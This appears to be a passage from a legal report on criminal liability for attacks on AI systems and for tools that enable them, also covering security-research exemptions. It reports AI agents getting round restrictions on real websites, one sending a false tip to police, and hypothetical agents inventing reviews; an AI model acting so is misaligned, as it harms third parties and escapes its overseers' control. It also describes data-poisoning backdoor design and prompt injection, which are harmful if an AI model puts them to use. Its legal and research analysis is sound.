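| Design of the trigger | A phrase that ordinary users never type, which makes the model leak data | A research test, or a marker planted to detect copying |
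| Test runs | Small models trained on different numbers of poisoned documents until the backdoor worked | The same experiment, done for research |
| Patterns in logs | One account that supplied nearly all the samples containing the trigger | A shared template or a popular phrase |
| Messages and searches | Instructions to a programmer, or questions about how a developer filters its data | Ordinary security work |
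| Motive | Payment from a competitor of the developer | Many people would gain from the failure without causing it |
| Concealment | Several false identities and deleted scripts | A wish for privacy |

The model's behaviour after the trigger appears is probably better evidence of intent than the trigger itself. A rare phrase proves little, because people sometimes plant one in their work to find out whether a developer has copied it. But a phrase that makes an email assistant forward its user's messages to a stranger has few harmless uses.

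Test runs could reveal intent just as clearly. Suppose someone trained small models on 100 and 250 poisoned documents, found that only 250 worked, and then posted that many. The records would show that the person knew what the documents could do and chose the number accordingly. Saved copies of the models and bills for computing time might survive even if the person deleted their notes.

The closest equivalent to Coscia's cancellation rules would be a script that makes poisoned samples and discards any that a human reviewer would notice. Its author would struggle to claim that the trigger was an accident. But researchers who study clean-label poisoning also write such scripts, to find out whether the attack is possible. A court would have to look at what the person did next, such as whether they kept the samples in a private test or warned the people running the data set.

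Such evidence would also be strong against the illustrator, who might test altered pictures on a model and choose changes that viewers barely notice. It would prove that the illustrator intended to spoil the training of any model that used the pictures, but not that this intention was wrong. The statute has to settle whether it was, or jurors will face the same difficulty as those who had to decide what "wrongful" meant in the Peraire-Bueno case.

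### Where attribution fails first

A poisoning investigation is most likely to fail before it reaches the question of intent, because investigators cannot identify who wrote the documents. In Coscia's case, the exchanges could identify the account that had sent each order. On the open web, a poisoner can post under a false name, and other sites may copy the text before a developer collects it. Months may pass before the trigger reveals the backdoor, and by then the site may have deleted its visitor and upload logs. In Korea, the charge over search-ranking software failed because server records were missing.

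Prosecutors may also struggle to link the documents to the model. Developers filter their data and remove duplicates, so a page their software collected may never have reached the training set. If it did, and the offence requires proof of a result, the prosecutor must also show that the page caused the backdoor. The most direct test is to train the model again without the suspect documents, which would be very expensive for a large model. Experts could test a smaller model instead, but the defence could argue that it might behave differently.

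An offence that needs no result, such as section 3 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act, spares the prosecution most of that work. But it does not help identify the author, and neither would a conduct-based offence, because the prosecution must still show who did the act.

Prompt injection will often be easier to trace. An email assistant's records may contain the hidden instruction, the message that carried it and the action the assistant took, all within seconds of each other. Investigators can start from that message, even if the sender used a false account.

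### Whose intent counts when software acts

Coscia did not consider each of his 450,000 large orders before his program placed it. The appeal court nonetheless treated him as already intending to cancel each order when the program placed it, because he had asked for software that would do so. Park wrote the program, but the relevant intent was that of Coscia, who commissioned and used it.

The Singapore Court of Appeal considered a related problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a contract case between the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine and B2C2, a firm that traded on it. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine cut its own trading program off from outside prices, and most of the offers on the exchange disappeared. B2C2's program was written to use a fallback price when it had too little market data. It sold about 309 ether, Ethereum's currency, at 10 bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the market rate. The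 buyers were other customers, whose positions Quoine's software was closing automatically.

Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. One of Quoine's defences was that the buyers were mistaken about the price and that B2C2 knew it. No person on either side had known about the trades as they happened, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted.

The majority considered what the programmer, Maxime Boonen, knew from when he wrote the program until the contracts were made. They asked whether he had foreseen that only someone acting under a mistake would accept the fallback price, and had meant to take advantage of that. They found that he had not, and B2C2 won its contract claim. Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. He thought such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone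 badly wrong.

The majority's approach suits programs that do the same thing whenever they receive the same input, as B2C2's did. If someone writes a script to post fake reviews whenever a competitor launches a product, a court can treat that person as intending every review. The approach is less useful when a person gives a system a goal and the system works out the method. The trial judge in *Quoine* had noted that the law might need to develop for artificial intelligence that could be said to have a mind of its own.

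### When a program finds the method itself

A trading program can learn to manipulate a market without being instructed to. In *Can an AI Perform Market Manipulation at Its Own Discretion?* (Mizuta, 2020), a program improved its strategy by trial and error in a simulated market. It learned that manipulating the price was the best strategy, although its builder had not intended that. If someone ran such a program on a real exchange, investigators would find no cancellation rule like Coscia's and no programmer who had heard an incriminating request.

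Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, argues that tests of intent do not work for systems whose decisions people cannot explain or predict. He proposes a sliding scale under which courts would apply the ordinary tests when people closely supervise a system they can understand, and less demanding tests when an owner lets an opaque system act with little supervision. The scale usefully makes owners answer for how much control they give up, but it would be hard to use in criminal law, where people need to know in advance what level of fault applies to them.

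When an AI agent acts, a court could still learn a lot from the owner's instructions, the agent's permissions, and any warnings the owner ignored. Many models write out their reasoning before acting, and this text may help too, though it does not always accurately explain why a model acted. An owner who reads there that an agent plans to invent reviews, and lets it continue, is in much the same position as a manager who lets an employee invent them.

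### A false tip to the police

The case is harder when nobody wanted anything like the result. In October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes unintended actions its Claude models took on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. Usually the model had met a restriction and found a way around it. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but cut off its internal evaluations from the live internet.

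In one incident in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam. *Fortune* reported that the police considered it "unacceptable" that Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident.

A person who knowingly sent such a tip could be prosecuted. Pennsylvania's offence of making false reports to the police requires knowledge, and nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip when the model sent it. American companies can be guilty of crimes that their employees commit at work, but a model is not an employee. So probably nobody would be guilty under an offence that requires intent. Legislatures could respond by punishing recklessness or negligence, or by making whoever deploys a system responsible for what it does.

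### Recklessness, negligence and deployer liability

Recklessness requires the least change to the law, because many offences already include it. Prosecutors would have to show that the people running an agent knew of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that it would enter false data somewhere, and ran the risk anyway. This becomes easier to show as companies publish their incidents, because a company that then gives a similar agent free access to the internet would find it harder to claim it was unaware of the risk.

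But liability for recklessness can reward ignorance. A company that monitors its agents closely will learn about their faults, while one that keeps no logs can say it didn't know about them. US courts limit this excuse by treating people who deliberately avoid learning a fact as if they knew it. This rule covers a manager who refuses to open a report, but it may not cover one who never thought to commission it.

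Negligence would cover that second manager, because it depends on what they should have noticed. Courts would need an agreed standard of reasonable care, which financial regulators have begun to set for trading. EU rules require firms to test their trading algorithms, monitor them as they run and be able to cancel all their orders at once. Similar duties for AI agents would give courts something definite to apply. A fine would suit such a breach better than prison, as in European market-abuse law.

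Deployer liability goes further because it applies regardless of state of mind. Its supporters can argue that the deployer chooses the task, grants the permissions and is best placed to stop the system. California has taken a step in this direction for civil claims. Since January 2026, defendants there who developed, modified or used an AI system have been barred from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. The claimant must still prove the rest of the case, so deployers are not automatically liable.

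In *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets*, Yadav (2016) doubts that any of the usual liability standards (intent, negligence or strict liability) works well for algorithmic trading, partly because even a careful firm cannot predict everything its algorithms will do. The same is true of AI agents, and strict liability would punish a firm that took every sensible precaution as heavily as one that took none.

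Strict liability has another drawback in input manipulation cases, because an agent may itself be the target. If an attacker's email makes someone's assistant send false data to a third party, the assistant's owner is a victim too. A civil court might reasonably make the owner pay for the damage and let them recover the money from the attacker, but convicting the owner of a crime would be unjust. The case against the attacker is simpler, because they intended the result and used another person's software to achieve it.

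The opposite problem arises when a promoter tells an agent to get chatbots to recommend a client's product, without saying how, and the agent invents customers and reviews. The promoter wanted the chatbots' answers to change but did not know that the reviews were false. If the offence required knowledge that they were false, the promoter could escape liability by leaving the fabrication to the software. An offence that required a purpose to change the answers, but only recklessness about whether the reviews were false, would cover a promoter who realised that the agent might make things up and let it publish anyway.

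## Offences of making and sharing manipulation tools

A person can contribute to an attack on an AI system by writing or sharing software that someone else uses to carry it out. A program that hides triggers in correctly labelled samples would help both an attacker and a developer checking whether a filter catches such samples. Both may run the same code, so a law against the tool has to rely heavily on what its maker or supplier intended, believed or knew.

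### The treaty's compromise

Article 6 of the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (the Budapest Convention) calls on members to criminalise making, selling, sharing or possessing certain tools. A program counts if someone designed or adapted it "primarily for the purpose of committing" an offence in Articles 2 to 5, which cover illegal access, interception, and interference with data or systems. The accused must also intend it to be used for such an offence. Countries may opt out of most of the Article, but not the part on selling or sharing passwords.

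The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* records a long debate over this wording. The drafters considered covering only tools designed exclusively for crime, but feared that prosecutors could hardly ever prove that a tool had no other purpose. They also rejected covering every tool and relying on intent alone. They compromised by covering tools designed "primarily" for crime, and expected this to exclude most dual-use tools, which have both lawful and criminal uses.

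Article 6(2) adds that the offence does not apply to people who make, share or possess a tool for a purpose other than committing one of those offences, "such as for the authorised testing or protection of a computer system". Authorised testing is an example, so the paragraph also protects a researcher who writes attack code to run on their own models. It gives less protection to a tester who sends crafted prompts to a company's live model without permission. If the test amounts to illegal access, the tester made the tool to commit an offence, even if their motive was good.

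The Article does not cover tools for computer forgery or fraud, the offences in Articles 7 and 8. It would therefore not normally cover a program that only writes fake reviews, like the one used for the Apollo-9 wristband.

### Four national tests

The UK, Germany, Japan and Korea each define the forbidden tool differently.

| Law | What the tool must be | State of mind or excuse | Maximum prison sentence for supplying it |
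|---|---|---|---|
| UK, Computer Misuse Act, section 3A | Any article, including a program or data | Intention that someone use it for a hacking offence, or belief that this is likely | 2 years |
| Germany, Criminal Code, section 202c | A program whose purpose is to commit a hacking offence | Expecting and accepting that someone will use it for one | 1 year at the time of the 2009 ruling |
| Japan, Penal Code, Article 168-2 | A program giving "unauthorized commands" that make a computer act against its user's intention | Purpose of running it on another person's computer, without legitimate grounds | 3 years |
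| Korea, Network Act, Article 48(2) | A program that can damage a system, data or another program, or interfere with its operation | No purpose stated, but a justifiable reason is an excuse | 5 years in the version reviewed in 2021 |

### Belief in the UK, purpose in Germany

The UK Parliament created section 3A through the *Police and Justice Act 2006*. *Computer misuse offences* gives the current text, which covers anyone who makes or supplies an article intending it to be used for an offence under the Computer Misuse Act, and anyone who obtains one to use or pass on for that purpose. It also covers anyone who supplies an article "believing that it is likely to be used" for such an offence. The article's design is irrelevant, so the UK relies on the accused's state of mind alone, an approach the treaty's drafters had declined to take.

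The belief offence worries security researchers most, because a supplier can commit it while hoping that nobody misuses the tool. The word "likely" is also ambiguous. If 10,000 people download a testing tool, it may be almost certain that one of them will commit a crime with it but very unlikely that any particular person will. A court that considered the whole audience would put the publisher of almost any popular security tool at risk. Section 3A has no express exception for testing, though someone who uses a tool only with the operator's consent does not commit the hacking offence.

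Germany's Federal Constitutional Court read section 202c much more narrowly in *Strafbarkeit des Vorbereitens des Ausspähens und Abfangens von Daten* (2009). Three people had challenged the section. The first managed a firm that tested clients' security by trying to break into their systems, partly with malware from anonymous hacker forums. The second, a Berlin professor, gave students tools such as nmap, which gathers information about other computers, and let anyone download them from his homepage. He knew a few students had misused them. The third used nmap on his own Linux computer.

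The court dismissed the complaints as inadmissible because, on the facts described, none of the three complainants risked prosecution. It held that the law covers a program only if someone developed or modified it with the intention of using it for a hacking offence, so being suitable for crime is not enough. That intention must also be visible from outside, for example in how the program is built or how its maker advertises it. The professor's tools and the Linux user's did not meet this test.

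Some of the testing firm's malware was probably made for committing offences. But the firm used it only on systems whose owners had agreed, so it was not preparing an offence. The court cited Article 6(2) in support, and advised such firms to reduce any remaining risk by documenting their procedures and their clients' consent.

The protection is weaker for someone who passes on real malware. Even a person who means well commits the offence if they expect recipients to use it illegally and accept that outcome. The court thought it natural to infer this state of mind when someone posts malware openly on the internet.

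The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, had objected that a program has no purpose apart from its user's. The court partly answered this objection by looking to the developer's intention, but left lower courts to decide what counts as visible evidence of that intention.

### Coinhive and the user's intention

Japan's test depends on what the program does to the person whose computer runs it. The leading case concerned Coinhive, a service launched in September 2017 that let website owners earn money from their visitors' computers. Code on the page made each visitor's processor do calculations for the cryptocurrency Monero until the visitor left. The website owner received 70% of the proceeds and Coinhive kept the rest.

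The defendant added the code to a website about music made with voice-synthesising software, without telling visitors or asking for their consent. Prosecutors charged him under Article 168-3, which punishes storing the kind of program that Article 168-2 forbids making or providing. The Yokohama District Court acquitted him, the Tokyo High Court convicted him and fined him 100,000 yen, and the Supreme Court of Japan (2022) unanimously restored the acquittal.

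The Supreme Court applied two tests. A program works against the user's intention if it does something that ordinary users should not be expected to recognise, given its name, the explanations provided and its possible uses. The Coinhive code met this test because the website did not mention it and few people then knew that websites earned money in this way.

The commands must also be improper. The court took this to mean socially unacceptable, considering mainly the program's effect on the computer and how people use it. The defendant had set the code's usage rate to 0.5, so it used slightly more electricity and slowed the processor too little for visitors to notice. The court compared the code to online advertisements, which society accepts even though they also use visitors' computers without asking. It added that websites' ability to earn money matters for the spread of information.

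All three courts agreed that the code worked against users' intention, and disagreed only about whether it was acceptable. The High Court had considered the same facts and stressed that visitors gained nothing and could not refuse. It rejected the comparison with advertisements because people can see them. To know beforehand whether the code was legal, a programmer would have had to predict which comparison the judges would prefer.

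In *不正指令電磁的記録に関する罪をめぐる一考察*, a study of the offence, Mieno (2023) argues that the Supreme Court's test is still unclear. Critics had feared a chilling effect on developers since the offence became law in 2011, and Mieno considers that a series of police cases over Coinhive in 2018 confirmed this fear. The Yokohama court also thought it excessive to prosecute without an earlier warning from the authorities.

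### Links to a looping pop-up

In early March 2019, before any court had ruled on the Coinhive case, police in Hyogo prefecture acted against people who had shared a link to a prank web page. JavaScript Weekly describes the page's code as an endless loop that displayed a message box with a cartoon face and a taunt that closing it was pointless. None of the three people first identified seems to have been accused of writing the code.

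According to Gizmodo, police gave a 13-year-old girl "guidance", a form of intervention for young offenders. Sophos News (2019), citing the broadcaster NHK, reports that police also searched the homes of a 47-year-old construction worker and an unemployed man, and were investigating three more people. grape Japan's *Japanese Police Chides Girl (13), Seeks Prosecution of Two Adults* reports that police wanted prosecutors to charge the two men.

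The case would have been weak under the test that the Supreme Court announced three years later. The page worked against its visitors' intention, because nobody expects a window that keeps coming back. But it only annoyed people until they shut the browser, so a court would probably not have found it socially unacceptable. Mieno makes a related criticism, that the Yokohama court's reasoning would treat even a harmless joke program as working against the user's intention.

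The later clarification did not help the people whose homes police had searched. When an offence depends on social acceptability, police have to judge what is acceptable before any court does. Sharing a link is also a very minor act to punish, although the Budapest Convention's drafters intended "making available" to include compiling links that help people obtain criminal tools.

### Capacity to disrupt in Korea

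Korea's Article 48(2) forbids anyone to transmit or distribute, without a justifiable reason, a program that can damage an information system or interfere with its operation. A prosecutor does not have to prove that the supplier wanted harm or that harm occurred.

Choi Seok-jin describes the main constitutional challenge in *Constitutional Court Rules "Malicious Program Distribution" Punishment Under Network Act Constitutional*. Two people had altered a company's dispatch program so that motorcycle couriers who used their version got jobs faster and avoided penalties for cancelling them. They charged 60,000 won a month for each installation and sold it 5,194 times in 13 months. A court gave one of them a suspended sentence of ten months and fined the other 2 million won.

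The challengers argued that "interfere with" was too vague. In 2021 South Korea's Constitutional Court unanimously disagreed. It reasoned that systems and methods of interference change too fast for a statute to list them, and that a person of ordinary common sense can understand the phrase. It relied partly on the Supreme Court's factors for deciding whether a program is malicious, which include the program's intended use, how it works, its effect on the system, and whether the system's operator agreed to its installation.

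The list makes the offence less strict than its wording, because "intended use" lets a court consider purpose as one factor among several. A security tester whose program can crash a server still depends on the court giving enough weight to the reason for writing it. The courier case was easier, since the sellers' program had no obvious use except to defeat the company's rules.

### The programmer who worked for a spoofer

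US prosecutors tried to convict a toolmaker, Jitesh Thakkar, as an accomplice to market manipulation. His company, Edge Financial Technologies, wrote trading software for Navinder Sarao, a British trader who later pleaded guilty to spoofing. Thakkar did no trading himself. Bloomberg Law's *Spoofing Programmer Mistrial Sparks Questions About Future DOJ Prosecutions* reports that the fee for the software was $24,000 and that Sarao's illegal profits were more than $13 million.

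The *Consent Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2020) describes the software's "Back-of-Book" function. Among orders at the same price, the exchange filled the earliest first, but it moved an order to the back of the queue if its size increased. Whenever enough new orders arrived behind Sarao's, the function reduced his order by one contract and then increased it by one, which moved it to the back again. If another trader still accepted any part of his order, the function immediately cancelled the rest.

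Michael Coscia's program had a similar cancellation rule, which helped to convict him. Thakkar's lawyers said the rule in his software had an innocent use, because it let the software provide "fill and kill" orders, which trade whatever they can immediately and cancel the rest, where an exchange did not offer them. They compared him to a shop assistant who sells a phone that a customer later uses in a drug deal.

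At the April 2019 trial in Chicago, the judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy because prosecutors had not shown that he and Sarao had agreed on anything criminal. The judge let the charges of aiding and abetting go to the jury but called the case "thin". He had refused to tell jurors that deliberately avoiding a fact can count as knowing it. The jury split ten to two in favour of acquittal. Two weeks later, according to Perkins Coie's *DOJ Abandons "Secondary" Spoofing Case* (2019), prosecutors asked the judge to dismiss the remaining charges, and he did.

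The CFTC did better in its civil case against Edge, which accepted an order finding that it had known of Sarao's plan. The evidence included emails, online meetings in which Sarao demonstrated what he wanted, and a written specification noting that he "doesn't want to be hit" on these orders. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court Orders Illinois Software Development Firm to Pay Penalty and Disgorgement* (2020), Edge had to pay $72,600 in total and was banned for two years from programming for the markets the agency regulates. But Edge settled without admitting or denying the findings, so they were not tested at trial. Jim Hamilton's blog (2020) reported that the CFTC also agreed to permanently drop its claims against Thakkar himself.

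Prosecutors could not persuade a jury that Thakkar knew enough to be guilty, even though he had one customer, whose instructions were in writing. If someone published a tool for anyone to download, prosecutors would have less evidence of what the publisher knew about any particular user, and would have to rely more on the tool itself and how the publisher described it.

### A poisoning toolkit and a research paper

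Suppose someone publishes a free toolkit that writes poisoned documents, tests the backdoor on a small model, and posts the documents where developers are likely to collect them. On the download page, the publisher invites people to sabotage commercial chatbots. Meanwhile, a university team publishes a paper on the same kind of backdoor, with code that plants it in models the team trained itself.

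The toolkit's publisher is most exposed in the UK and Germany. The invitation is good evidence of intention under section 3A in the UK and of a visible criminal purpose under section 202c in Germany. Section 202c also applies to tools for altering data and for computer sabotage. In both countries, the prosecutor must still show that poisoning a model would be one of the listed offences. That is easier under section 3 of the UK Act, which requires no actual impairment, than under Germany's computer sabotage offence, which requires serious disruption. Protest tools such as Nightshade and Poison Fountain, which people use to spoil training data, would raise the same questions.

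Japan's offence fits the toolkit badly because the program does what the person running it wants. It would be as hard to call the poisoned documents improper commands as it is under Korea's law on obstructing business, and a toolkit for prompt injection would again fit better. In Korea, the toolkit is plainly a program, but its publisher could argue that it only produces text and that any interference happens later, when a developer chooses to train on that text.

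The university team is safest in Germany. It wrote its code to measure a weakness, so the code lacks a criminal purpose even if the team expects someone to misuse it. If an attacker adapts the code, the adapted version may be a criminal tool, but that does not change the purpose of the original. In Japan, the team could point out that its code does what the documentation describes, and could also argue that research is a legitimate ground for sharing it. The code is as capable of disruption as the toolkit, so in Korea the team would need a court to accept research as a justifiable reason.

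The UK's belief offence is the most awkward for the team. Papers on attacks often stress how practical the attack is, because that makes the finding important. A prosecutor could quote such a passage as evidence that the team believed criminals were likely to use its code. The team could answer that it believed only that the method would work, and that attackers could have written the code themselves. That answer would be harder to give the more seriously the paper warned developers about the danger.

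## Security testing: evidence of chilling and the drafting of exemptions

A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful activity because they fear the law might reach it, as when a university team withholds its attack code because prosecutors might misread it. Some companies doubt that the effect is common. In a dispute over an exemption from copyright law, the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, objected that researchers had produced "very little" evidence of it. Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues (2017) sought to provide such evidence in *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research*. They surveyed researchers and separately tested how companies respond to requests for permission to look for flaws in their products.

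### Threats, abandoned tests and fears

The team emailed survey invitations to 1,369 people who had taken part in public mailing lists about software vulnerabilities. The final sample was 110 people, about 8% of those invited.

| What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Someone had sued them over their research | Just under 2% |
| Someone had threatened them with legal action | 22% |
| They had dropped or changed a project because they feared legal action | About 26% |
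| They agreed that legal concerns had stopped them studying a target | Over 38% |
| They had feared legal action | 49% |

The figure for threats is probably the most reliable, because people remember a lawyer's letter better than their reasons for not starting a project. But the threats ranged from emails hinting at a breach of licence terms to a case in which a manufacturer's lawyers threatened a researcher with several lawsuits and with arrest under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

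The figures for abandoned work are rougher, with two similar questions producing 26% and 38%. A quarter of those who said they had never feared legal action also agreed that legal concerns had made them avoid a target. The written answers are more informative. More than 15 people said they had stopped researching certain targets. One "sat on a vuln for a decade" and another destroyed their notes. Others published anonymously, and one treated a threat as a reason to publish.

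The survey also asked about four other reasons for not studying a target, such as a lack of computing power. Respondents were 1.5 times as likely to strongly agree that legal concerns were a reason as they were, on average, for the other four. But they were also slightly more likely to strongly disagree, so the law seems to matter a great deal to some researchers and hardly at all to others.

For the other half of the study, two academics and two independent researchers asked 75 makers of consumer electronics and software for permission to test a product. Fifteen agreed, five refused and 39 never replied. The rest gave no clear answer or asked for a phone call, which the study's rules did not allow. All but two of the companies that agreed imposed conditions, and four wanted control over what the researchers published. When requests that may never have arrived and exchanges the team ended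 are excluded, academics got permission from 13 of 33 companies and independent researchers from 2 of 20. Testers who ask first will therefore often get no answer, especially if they have no university affiliation.

### What the surveys leave open

People chose whether to answer the survey, which could have distorted the results in either direction. Those who had received threats had more reason to complete a questionnaire about the challenges researchers face, but any who gave up research after a threat may no longer have been reading the mailing lists. The 22% therefore applies to the people who answered, not to security researchers in general. The survey also cannot show how many flaws went unfound or whether the abandoned tests would have been safe.

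It is also weak evidence about criminal law in particular. The question about fear gave a cease-and-desist letter and a civil lawsuit as examples, so many respondents may have had a copyright or contract claim in mind. The study came out before *Van Buren* and the US Justice Department's 2022 policy on research. No survey appears to have repeated its questions since then, so nobody knows whether those changes made researchers less afraid.

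The British surveys are weaker evidence. The CyberUp Campaign, which has lobbied for a research defence since 2017, surveyed the industry in 2020 with the trade body techUK. Four in five respondents said they worried about breaking the law in their work, but this figure measures fear, not threats or abandoned tests. When the campaign invited people to take its 2024 survey, it asked for "indisputable evidence" to convince ministers that the Computer Misuse Act needed changing (CyberUp Campaign, *Latest News*, 2026). Professionals with no complaint about the Act had little reason to take part, so the answers may all be true but cannot show how common the problem is.

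In interviews, researchers can explain what they do about their fears. Help Net Security's *How security researchers deal with risks stemming from their activities* describes a study in which researchers had limited their own work, sometimes to reduce legal risk and sometimes to protect third parties or their reputations. A legislature would want some of this restraint, so not every test that a researcher gives up is a loss. In *Research on legal risk experiences*, Sunoo Park announces a newer interview project on US and UK law. It asks for good experiences as well as bad ones, which should reduce the bias in who volunteers.

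### Account bans and contracts

The products in the 2017 study were mostly devices that a researcher could buy and take apart. A commercial AI model usually runs on its developer's servers, so the developer can end a test by closing the tester's account. In January 2024 the film artist Reid Southen showed that the image generator Midjourney would reproduce frames from well-known films. Midjourney banned him, and banned him again when he opened a new account.

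*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre and colleagues, 2024) argues that companies' terms of service and their enforcement discourage good-faith testing. Some researchers fear losing their accounts or facing legal action if they test a model or publish what they find. In a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre said that researchers had lost access at many companies, and that less established researchers also worried about their chances of getting a job at those companies. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) describes the possibility of a ban as an implied threat. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the major developers' policies as of February 2025 and found that none offered comprehensive protection.

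This work identifies a plausible deterrent but does not measure it. Longpre and colleagues based their proposals on their own experience of testing AI systems and did not count the tests that researchers abandoned.

Confidentiality agreements can also deter people from reporting software flaws. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates such reports, urges companies not to demand these agreements, because many people would leave a flaw unreported rather than sign. Security specialist Katie Moussouris told TechTarget (2021) that companies were drawing researchers into restrictive agreements "under false pretenses", particularly through firms that run bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws).

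In October 2024, the US Copyright Office recommended against an exemption for researchers who test generative AI for bias and other harmful behaviour. US copyright law forbids people to bypass digital locks on protected works, and the Office considers requests for exemptions every three years. The Justice Department's computer crime section supported this one. The Office accepted that the research mattered, but found that the obstacles the researchers described came mostly from the companies' control of their own platforms, through account rules and bans, and not from the law on digital locks. An exemption would therefore not have restored access for researchers whose accounts were banned. Adding an intent requirement to every hacking offence would also leave those rules and bans in place.

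New AI laws could also discourage security testing indirectly. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) finds that the ten US state bills it reviews regulate developers, not researchers, and that none includes a safe harbour for security research done with AI. Michigan's bill, for example, would require large developers to plan for a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model", meaning a large general-purpose model. A cautious developer might respond by blocking any request that looks like hacking, including one from a tester who has permission to examine the target system.

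### Eight protections compared

| Protection | Whom it binds | Who has to prove what | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Justice Department policy, 2022 | Federal prosecutors, as internal guidance | Nobody in court. Prosecutors judge the evidence they have | Testing solely in good faith, designed to avoid harm, with the results used mainly to improve security |
| *Sandvig v. Barr*, 2020 | No other court, though others may follow it | Prosecutors must prove more than a breach of a website's terms | None about motive |
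| US copyright exemption for security research (the Office refused the AI request) | People who enforce the ban on bypassing digital locks | Supporters must justify the exemption, and a researcher must show that they fit it | Good faith, and a lawfully acquired device or the owner's permission |
| Belgian statute | Belgian prosecutors and criminal courts | The accused makes the claim plausible, then the prosecution must disprove it | No intent to defraud or harm, proportionate methods, quick reporting, no publication without official consent |
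| Portuguese statute | Portuguese prosecutors and criminal courts | Under the usual rule, doubt favours the accused | A sole aim of finding flaws, proportionate methods, immediate reporting, deletion of data |
| UK proposal | UK prosecutors and courts, for section 1 only | Not settled | Reportedly accredited British nationals who only scan systems |
| UN Convention against Cybercrime | Countries that join, if they choose the option | The prosecution must prove dishonest or criminal intent | None beyond the absence of that intent |
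| Company safe harbour | The company that adopts it | A researcher in a dispute would have to show that they kept to the rules | The company's own rules |

### Prosecutors' guidance and a judge's narrow reading

Under Justice Department policy, federal prosecutors should decline a case under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if the evidence shows that the accused did, and intended to do, good-faith security research. Such research means accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results primarily to make that class of device or service safer. IBM (2025) uses almost the same definition in its promise to researchers.

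An accused person cannot rely on the policy in court, and the department can change it without asking Congress. Nor does it bind state prosecutors or companies that sue. It also refers to a "security flaw or vulnerability". Getting a chatbot to leak another customer's records clearly exposes one, but getting it to give racist advice may not, which is partly why AI researchers wanted a separate exemption.

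British police have offered similar reassurance less formally. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* reports that a researcher who had entered a criminal's network raised the legal risk with a senior officer, who told the researcher not to worry because prosecutors would consider the public interest. Researchers objected that a firm cannot get insurance or instruct its staff on that basis.

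*Sandvig v. Barr* protected researchers by narrowing the offence. Academics at Northeastern University wanted to create fake profiles on recruitment websites to find out whether the sites' algorithms discriminated by race or sex, but the sites' terms banned false information. Before anyone had tried to prosecute them, the academics sued, arguing that the access offence in the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act violated their right to free speech. Judge John Bates accepted that their fear of prosecution was well founded enough for them to bring the case. But he held that breaking a public website's terms is not by itself a crime under the Act, so he dismissed the case without deciding the free-speech question.

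The academics in *Sandvig* planned to manipulate an algorithm's input by feeding it false data to study its response. In Korea, their fake profiles would count as false information, and they would have to argue that they had not impaired the sites' processing. Under Judge Bates's reading, motive was irrelevant, so they did not have to prove that theirs was good. But the same reading also protects a fraudster with a fake profile, whom prosecutors would have to charge under another law.

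### Belgium and Portugal

Belgium has protected researchers by statute since February 2023, even when a system's owner has not agreed to the test. The current version, in a 2024 cybersecurity law, requires a researcher to send a short report to the organisation and the national cybersecurity centre within 24 hours of finding a flaw, and a full one within 72 hours. The researcher must not intend to defraud or harm anyone, must do no more than is needed to confirm the flaw, and must not publish it without the centre's consent.

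Portugal's exemption came into force on 3 April 2026, according to ECIJA's *New Cybersecurity Legal Framework comes into force in Portugal* (2026). Woolslayer (2025), in *A Safer Future for Security Research*, lists its conditions. Researchers must act only to find vulnerabilities, use proportionate methods and immediately tell the system's owner, the holder of any data involved and the national authority. They must not disrupt the system or alter its data, and they have ten days after the flaw is fixed to delete any data they obtained. The law also rules out techniques including phishing, social engineering, stealing credentials and installing malware.

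The condition on money is less clear. Woolslayer describes a ban on improper financial gain, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Portugal Revises Cybercrime Law to Protect Security Researchers* describes a ban on acting for economic advantage. The text allows researchers their normal professional pay, but someone hoping to earn a bounty for a particular flaw would want clearer guidance.

Both statutes combine an intent requirement with rules about conduct. The conduct rules are easier to check, since investigators can see from a dated email whether someone reported a flaw in time. But legislators wrote these rules for ordinary software, and the rules fit AI models awkwardly. Social engineering normally means deceiving people, so it is unclear whether a tester who tells a chatbot a false story to get round its safeguards has used a banned technique. The deadline for deleting data rests on the assumption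 that someone will eventually fix the flaw, but a developer may only make a model less likely to be manipulated by a particular prompt.

Poisoning tests fit the exemptions for security research worst. Portugal's exemption forbids researchers to alter data and protects them only if they did not create the vulnerability. Someone who adds a trigger to a public data set to see whether it gets through creates a vulnerability, even if they report it the same day.

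### The UK's proposed defence

The security minister, Dan Jarvis, said in December 2025 that the government was considering a statutory defence for researchers (Computer Weekly, 2025). In March 2026 the government whip Lord Katz told the House of Lords that officials had briefed more than 100 industry and expert stakeholders on a limited defence (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). Reform of the Computer Misuse Act should come through a National Security Bill, according to the CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign welcomes King's Speech commitment to update the Computer Misuse Act*.

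In May, people who had seen the plans told The Record that the defence would cover only scanning of systems connected to the internet. Researchers would have to stop when they found a flaw, without confirming that it was real. Only British nationals with a particular accreditation would qualify, and they would have to do the work in person. About 300 people hold that accreditation, roughly 0.4% of the country's security workforce. The consultant Jen Ellis said that such limits would "criminalise the individual, not the act". The plans also did not address whether researchers could use an AI agent to do the scanning.

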